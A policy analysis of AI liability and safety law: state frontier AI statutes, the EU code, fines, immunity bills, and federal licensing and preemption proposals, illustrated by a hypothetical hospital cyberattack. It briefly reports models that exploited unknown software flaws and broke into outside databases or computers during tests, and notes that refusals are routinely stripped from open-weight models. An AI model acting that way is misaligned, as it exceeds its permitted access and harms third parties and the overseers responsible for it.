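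The EU code takes more account of how a developer releases its model. It calls for safeguards that, given the release method, can withstand attempts to remove them, including by further training. No current safeguard reliably does that for a downloaded model, so a strict reading of the code would prevent many open releases of very capable models. The AI Act's exemptions for open-source models do not cover models with systemic risk.

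The state laws require a developer's framework to describe how the developer secures "unreleased" weights, but they don't set a standard for that security. A theft of weights is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a criminal group copied a closed model's weights and used them against the hospital, and the only result was the $200 million loss, the developer would not have to report the theft under that clause in any of the three states. The EU code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious security breaches, including theft of weights, whether or not anyone is hurt. A state that learned of a theft early could warn hospitals before the attack, so requiring a report only after someone is hurt gives up most of its value.

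The deadline for reporting an incident starts only when the developer learns of it. California allows 15 days from discovery. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. These rules work for a developer that hosts its model and reads its alerts. They do little for open-weight releases, and even a developer that hosts its model can reduce what it has to report by keeping fewer logs. The laws require a developer's framework to say how it identifies incidents, but they set no minimum effort for doing so.

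The hospital could also report the attack, since all three states must give the public a way to report critical safety incidents, but an attack this small would probably not qualify. Officials must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. The EU code suggests that developers look for incidents in police and media reports, research papers and social media, and make it easy for users and other outsiders to report misuse to them. Developers can probably do no more than this for downloaded models.

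Victims will also struggle to learn from other people's reports, because the three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws and will publish only anonymised summaries. If the hospital sued a developer, a court might still order the developer to hand over its copy of a report.

### Fines and the price of a safeguard

The safeguard in the hospital case costs $1.5 million a year. No state law requires it, so a developer risks a fine only if it promised the safeguard in its framework and didn't provide it. California's largest fine for one violation is $1 million, so a developer that quietly dropped the safeguard would save $0.5 million a year even if the state caught it every year. When investigators can identify the model one time in four, the threat of ordinary damages reduces that saving by $0.4 million, but the developer still comes out $0.1 million ahead.

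New York and Illinois can fine a developer up to $3 million for a violation after its first. To be sufficient, the fine must add $1.1 million a year to the incentive that the threat of damages already provides, which would require the developer to have about a 37% chance of paying the full $3 million each year. If the state caught the developer one year in five, the expected fine would be $0.6 million, and the total incentive, including the threat of damages, would be only $1 million. Illinois might reach 37% because developers there will be audited every year, but the Attorney General would still have to sue and a judge would have to impose the maximum. New York has no audit, so detection there is more likely to depend on leaks and chance.

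These calculations treat a year without the safeguard as a single violation. The statutes don't define what counts as one violation, and if a court counted every missed account review separately, the total could be far higher. European fines can be large even without separate counting. A developer with a worldwide turnover of $10 billion could face a fine of $300 million. If the Commission caught it one year in five and imposed the maximum each time, the expected fine would be $60 million a year.

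However, a developer in the United States can avoid fines at less expense by removing the promise from its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The fines therefore punish broken promises much more than weak safeguards. They may also make lawyers wary of letting engineers make specific promises, since vague ones are harder to break.

The state laws leave existing rights to sue in place, so the hospital keeps its negligence claim. If the developer broke a published promise, that would help the hospital show carelessness. The laws therefore help victims in a way their penalty clauses don't, by creating evidence before the attack that is available even if nobody finds the attacker. New York's Act also confirms that a large developer may argue that another person was responsible for the harm. This isn't a new defence, but it is particularly convenient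 for the developer when that person can't be found to answer it.

### The first year of SB 53

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law mainly as a way of producing evidence. The state lets companies design their own precautions but requires them to disclose their reasons, and government bodies check their claims. Legislators can then use the results to write better rules.

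The case for collecting evidence grew stronger during the law's first year. Ziosi and her co-authors note that models found and exploited previously unknown software weaknesses and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious. They also credit SB 53 with inspiring the New York and Illinois laws, which is probably its clearest effect so far.

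But the report also lists unfinished work. California still has to decide which companies the policy should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incoming information about incidents. It also needs more capacity to evaluate models, and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Those last two gaps are serious because verification is the second half of the system. Some of the report's contributors have since joined organisations with an interest in the law. One now works for the California office that receives incident reports, and another for Anthropic.

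Before the law took effect, the advocacy group ARI predicted the verification problem. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that enforcement would have to rely on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions of the California Attorney General". The Illinois audit will address part of that criticism starting in 2028.

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours markets over regulation, is more satisfied. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), which compares the three state laws, concludes that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. On this view, the main benefit is that developers have to keep their safety commitments. The California Legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, so SB 53 may have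 changed their plans very little, but it did make those plans harder to abandon quietly when a competitor releases something first.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the same pattern in several states, where the more demanding bills failed and modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. This pattern helps explain why American legislators settled on duties that leading companies could already meet. Because those companies could already meet them, a published framework is weak evidence that a law has made anyone safer.

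The first official figures are due from California. From 1 January 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and its Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. A low count of incidents will be hard to interpret because the definition of an incident is so narrow.

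### Promises to the White House

The federal government has relied mainly on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The companies agreed to maintain strong internal controls, have an independent auditor assess whether they work, and set up a board committee to consider the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to its text, it may make sense to turn these steps into law later.

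The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence (SI) Force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a schedule for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place and should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

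The deadlines aren't legally binding on the companies. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which first reported them, as calling the accord "nonbinding", and Stan also describes the pledges as voluntary. The companies may hire their auditors a month before the standards exist, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Still, the accord could bring outside auditors into six major companies a year before Illinois requires them.

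State law could make part of the accord enforceable. California's SB 53 forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a covered company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor might face a fine. But a company probably could not use the accord to satisfy the Illinois law. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own only if that standard requires comparable audits and incident reports, and a voluntary pledge requires neither.

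Other federal measures may be more forceful, though their legal status is less clear. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), an automated news summary and so a weak source, reports that in October the administration required AI companies to report security incidents, without specifying penalties. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that a proposed licensing law would in effect formalise the administration's current approach to releasing advanced models. If they are right, developers already have to consider the government's view before a release, whatever the statutes require. This pressure can stop a dangerous model without anyone identifying a misuser, but it depends on which administration is in office, and a company in China has much less reason to yield to it.

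## Bills that would add liability, immunity or licensing

The frontier AI laws already enacted do not change victims' rights to sue. Some pending bills would protect developers from victims' claims, and others would make those claims easier to win. A third group would have outsiders test a model and let the government stop its release. Congress had passed none of the federal bills by early December 2026, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

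The next Congress may be more receptive. Democrats won control of both chambers in November and plan bills on independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. They may also clarify when AI companies are responsible for harm.

### Immunity for the largest disasters

Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in February 2026. It would protect developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a human did it.

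A developer would lose the immunity if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, it would also need to have published a safety protocol, followed it before release, and published a report on the model's risk assessments. It would not need to publish either document if it did not reasonably foresee that the new model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated. A developer that had written a similar protocol could instead qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's code of practice or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models.

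SB 3444 would not affect the hospital's claim, because the $200 million loss is too small and the attacker supervised the model's work. It would matter much more to victims of a terrorist who used a model to make a nerve agent and was never identified. Suppose the attack seriously injured 99 people and a court valued each injury at $2 million. A developer found careless would owe $198 million. With 150 such injuries, the developer would owe nothing if it met the bill's conditions.

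The 150 victims would then have no claim against the terrorist or the developer. They could rely on their own insurance or public assistance, or sue somebody else, such as a careless chemical supplier. SB 3444 does not create a compensation fund. Even the law that gives gun makers immunity lets victims sue a company that knowingly broke a gun sales law, if the violation helped cause the shooting. Under SB 3444, a host that followed its protocol until release and then ignored its own alerts would stay immune unless a court found it reckless.

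OpenAI supports SB 3444. It told Wired that this approach reduces the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). It also hopes that state laws will inform a national framework. Supporters could also argue that damages deter little once they exceed what a developer owns, so legislators should rely on regulation for catastrophes. But the largest developers could pay far more than $1 billion, and SB 3444 replaces liability with little regulation, since developers write their own protocols and nobody has to approve them.

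Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the bill sets "the bar very low" because it will be very hard to prove that a developer caused harm intentionally. Gabriel Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible". Anthropic also opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

Anthropic backed a rival Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would require developers to publish a public safety and child protection plan and would create an incident reporting system. It would also make developers liable if their models caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. An injured child among the hospital's patients might try to use that provision, but would have to show that the model caused the injury. As Munis describes the bill, adults harmed by a misuser would gain no new claim.

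Illinois later enacted a different bill, SB 315, which requires audits and leaves existing claims intact. SB 3444 and SB 3261 will lapse in January 2027, when the current General Assembly ends, unless legislators pass them first.

In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would also offer immunity in return for disclosure. VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) calls it the first stand-alone bill to pair a conditional liability shield with a duty to disclose information about a model's training. The immunity covers errors that arise when a professional, such as a doctor, uses AI to serve a client. As introduced in the Senate, the bill preserves claims under state law over conduct outside professional use, so it would not block a suit over the hospital attack.

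### A federal right to sue

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would make it easier to sue AI developers. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. According to the committee's summary, liability would give companies a reason to prioritize safety instead of rushing their products to market.

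The bill would settle several points in the hospital's favour. It treats AI systems as products and makes a developer strictly liable if its model was defective and "unreasonably dangerous when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". Misuse alone would not defeat the hospital's claim. The bill's definition of harm includes financial injury, so lost income would count. It also applies to any "sale or distribution", which appears to cover free downloads.

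Open-weight developers would have a defence if the harm came solely from a "substantial modification" that they had neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. People have removed the refusals from thousands of models, so a developer would struggle to argue that it had not anticipated this. A victim who claimed careless design would still usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. The hospital might argue that the developer could have hosted the model instead of publishing it, but a court could treat a hosted model as a different product.

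The hospital group might not be able to bring the case itself. The bill covers harm to businesses and its definition of a claimant includes corporations, but the section on who may sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. An injured patient could clearly sue under the bill. The hospital would need a court to read the list broadly or the sponsors to correct it.

A second drafting problem makes it unclear how much the developer would pay. The bill defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses an AI system for personal or commercial purposes, which includes the attacker. If a developer and a deployer both contributed to the harm, each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". "Jointly and severally" suggests that the developer would owe the hospital's whole loss, but "portion" suggests only its own share.

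Under the bill, a deployer may have to pay what the developer would have owed if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The bill has no matching rule that makes a developer pay a missing deployer's share, which is what the hospital would need. The existing rule could still help if the attacker used a Chinese open-weight model hosted by an American company, because the hospital could sue the host in the developer's place.

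Before making a model available in the United States, foreign developers would have to appoint an agent there to receive legal papers. An agent makes it easier to start a lawsuit, but the hospital would still need to find assets to collect from.

Victims would have four years to sue, starting when they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. That would help if investigators took two years to match the malware to a host's logs. The bill would also let a court infer a defect from circumstantial evidence if the incident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. This would be little use to the hospital, since criminals also shut down hospitals without AI. None of these provisions would reveal whose model the attacker had downloaded.

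### Duties of care and models that act on their own

Several other proposals would create duties, but how much these would help victims depends on details still being negotiated. In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft of nearly 300 pages, the Trump America AI Act. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (Stone, 2026) describes it as imposing liability and a duty of care on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. Such a statutory duty would make a judge less likely to dismiss the hospital's negligence claim, but the hospital would still have to prove causation.

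*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a bill with a narrower duty. It would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Cruz has mentioned biological and nuclear threats, so the $200 million hospital attack might fall outside the duty. The reported terms do not specify whether victims could sue over a breach, and the senators had not published a text at the time of the report.

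In October 2026 a House Democrat released a draft bill meant to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. On the same day, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework on catastrophic risks. When the misuser cannot be traced, whether a liability bill helps victims depends on which obstacle it removes. Recognising a developer's duty would help a hospital that had logs from the model's host, but the victim of an attack that used a downloaded model would also need a rule making it easier to prove which model the attacker used.

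The SAFE AI Act also has a liability clause, though it may not be aimed at deliberate misuse. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on 19 November and a draft text on 2 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe the draft as making developers liable for "unintended actions their models take against third-parties". That description fits cases where a model breaks into an outside company's computers during a test. Jacobs cited such incidents in her office's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

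The clause, as described, fits the hospital attack poorly. The model wrote the code the attacker asked for, and he used it himself. If he had instead told an AI agent to break into the hospital, he would have intended the agent's action but the developer would not have. The hospital could then recover only if the clause referred to the developer's intention. Hashim and colleagues' summary does not make clear whose intention counts, so it would be a mistake to treat the draft as a remedy for deliberate misuse.

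### Who would test models and who could stop them

Bills on testing and licensing apply before anyone is hurt, so they don't depend on there being a misuser or a victim. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an early example, a bill from Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. Congress now has three more detailed proposals, along with a draft that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers.

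| Proposal | Status in December 2026 | Who tests | Who can stop a model | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Introduced 23 July | Private verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | Overridden on transparency, audits and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Revised by its Democratic co-author | Independent verifiers | The federal government | Kept |
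| MONITOR Act | Introduced 3 December | Independent verifiers | The federal government, by refusing approval | Kept |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft text released 2 December | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary | Kept |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked in October; Anthropic promised changes | Registered private evaluators | A federal court, if Commerce asks | Overridden on much the same subjects as in the July FRONTIER Act |

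Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and others sponsored the July version of the FRONTIER Act. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would require developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary.

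The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90. Renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also comes closer than the state laws to covering an attacker who supervises his model. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes help in developing a "cyber weapon" and doesn't require the model to act unsupervised. But its casualty and damage thresholds match those in the state laws, so an attack on one hospital would still be too small to qualify.

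The help must also be "not publicly available". A developer might argue that its model's help was publicly available if people could already download a similar model. Like the state laws, the bill rules out this argument for information that a model outputs, but it does not clearly do so for other assistance.

Fines under the July bill could reach $1 million per violation per day. A developer that promised the $1.5 million safeguard in the hospital case and then dropped it for a full year could be fined up to $365 million. A chance of about 0.3% that the government would collect that maximum would be enough to add the missing $1.1 million to the developer's expected costs, compared with about 37% under New York's $3 million fine. Federal rules would also set minimum requirements for the developer's framework, so it could not avoid the fines simply by promising less.

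Trahan's revision keeps independent verifiers but sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues. Obernolte had not joined it by early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further and requires approval before a developer can release an advanced model. Schiff announced it in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. He had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that the law should require every AI company to have truly independent monitors working inside it.

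The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet federal safety standards, and the government itself would test each model before the developer used it, even internally. Testing at that stage could reveal a danger while the weights were still on the developer's own machines. Finding the danger early also matters if a thief later copies the weights. Government evaluators don't depend on a developer's fees, but the government would have to hire enough of them. Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

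### After the weights are public

All of these powers apply to the developer, so they become much weaker once it has published the weights. An emergency order could stop further downloads, but it would not disable the attacker's copy, and neither would SB 1047's shutdown requirement. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. That order would have the same limit.

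A licence is more useful for open-weight models than a power to issue emergency orders, because the government has to decide before the developer publishes the model. The official or verifier would need to test a copy with its refusals removed. The July FRONTIER Act contains part of this approach. It treats releasing weights as a "substantial modification" when the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, even if the developer had already assessed the hosted version. But it does not require the developer to get permission before release.

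The July bill also improves on the state laws by making theft of weights reportable even if no one is hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the bill's four triggers for an incident report require no harm, while the government can act only on very large risks. Officials could therefore learn that someone had stolen a model that could be used to shut down a hospital, and warn hospitals, but have no grounds for an order against the developer.

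A licensing law, like other American restrictions on open weights, would not bind developers in China, so the case for it is strongest for models much more capable than those people can already download.

### Whether following the rules should protect a developer

If Congress adopts both liability and regulation, it has to decide whether a developer that followed every rule can still be liable when its model contributes to an attack. Compliance could be a full defence, one piece of evidence among others, or irrelevant.

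SB 3444 makes compliance a defence to all but intentional or reckless harm. The best argument for such a safe harbour is that developers should be able to know in advance what the law requires. A jury that has just heard about a closed hospital may decide in hindsight that any missing precaution was obviously needed. Protection could also make developers less afraid of what their own tests might reveal. But this argument assumes that a competent regulator sets the rules and keeps them up to date, and it is much less convincing when the developer writes its own protocol.

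Under the AI LEAD Act, a model that breaks a safety rule counts as defective with respect to the risk that the rule addresses. A court may consider compliance as evidence that a model is not defective, but does not have to treat it as conclusive. Compliance carries less weight than a breach because a regulator sets only a minimum, and the developer knows more about its own model. If a developer's staff have found a cheap safeguard, the developer should not be able to ignore it because no rule mentions it. This approach makes liability harder to predict, since two juries can disagree about the same precaution.

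Under strict liability, a developer must pay for harm whether or not it complied with its duties. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risks, published a summary of a model bill that would add strict liability for frontier developers without displacing existing claims or regulators' powers. The bill would allow class actions and give victims six years from discovering an injury to sue. The institute argues that this would give developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. Strict liability also makes developers, rather than bystanders, bear the risk that remains after developers have done everything required.

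The choice affects precautions, as a small change to the hospital example shows. Suppose regulators already require the $1.5 million safeguard, which leaves a 0.2% yearly chance of the $200 million attack. An additional measure that no rule requires would cost $80,000 a year and cut the chance to 0.1%. It would save the hospital an expected $200,000 a year, so it is worth adopting. The table shows how much the measure would reduce the developer's expected damages. In the second row, a developer that omits the measure is careless and pays for every attack traced to its model, while one that adopts it pays for none.

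| How compliance counts | Saving if the model is always identified | Saving if it is identified 1 time in 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full defence | $0 | $0 |
| Evidence only; the jury finds the omission careless | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| Irrelevant (strict liability) | $200,000 | $50,000 |

With a full defence, the developer never spends the $80,000. Under strict liability, it spends the money only if victims can usually identify the model. Treating compliance as evidence leads the developer to spend it in both columns, but only because the jury is certain to find the omission careless. If the jury accepted compliance as enough, the developer would save nothing by taking the measure, as under a full defence. If the attacker used a downloaded model that nobody could ever identify, the saving would be zero in every row, and only a new rule requiring the measure would change the developer's behaviour.

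### Which state laws would survive

Federal bills also have to settle whether to override state law, a step lawyers call preemption. Supporters want developers to face one set of rules. In their summary of the July FRONTIER Act, quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors stress avoiding a patchwork of state regulations. Opponents want states to remain free to act when Congress is slow or its rules prove weak.

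Obernolte and Trahan first proposed blocking state laws on AI development for three years, in a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, released in June 2026 (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). According to LawAI (2026), a legal research group, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept an override of state laws, and the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model helped persuade Trahan.

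The July bill narrowed the override to catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. California, New York and Illinois could no longer impose their own duties on these subjects, but the bill expressly preserved generally applicable laws, so the hospital's negligence claim would probably survive. By December, none of the three main proposals would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues consider a remarkable political shift. Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as a minimum standard that states could exceed.

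A federal override of state liability law would hurt victims of an untraceable attacker more than an override of state reporting duties. Federal officials could collect incident reports in place of state officials, but a federal fine would not replace the damages that victims could no longer claim. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft statute, tried to separate the two. It combined transparency rules and a three-year pause in state AI regulation with a stronger role for the common law, the judge-made law that includes negligence.

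Federal law could also override immunity that a state grants to developers. SB 3444 would stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers. A state also cannot bar a claim that Congress has created, so victims in Illinois could sue under the AI LEAD Act if both it and SB 3444 became law.

The dispute centred on Anthropic's draft bill after Politico published it on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

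*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is under current law. Evaluators would register with the government but would not need a licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

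Anthropic's draft and the July FRONTIER Act have more in common than this criticism suggests. Both would override state laws on much the same subjects, and both would limit which federal officials could restrict a model. But the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary suspend a model and defend the decision afterward, while Anthropic's draft would keep the model available until a judge ruled against it.

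Requiring a judge's approval protects developers from officials who act on weak evidence or for political reasons. A company that hosts its model can still withdraw it after losing in court. But a developer cannot recall weights it has already published, so a ruling that comes after publication is too late.

An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The company later conceded its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and told lawmakers it would rewrite it. Rewriting that wording would not by itself address the objections about unlicensed evaluators or the need to go to court first.
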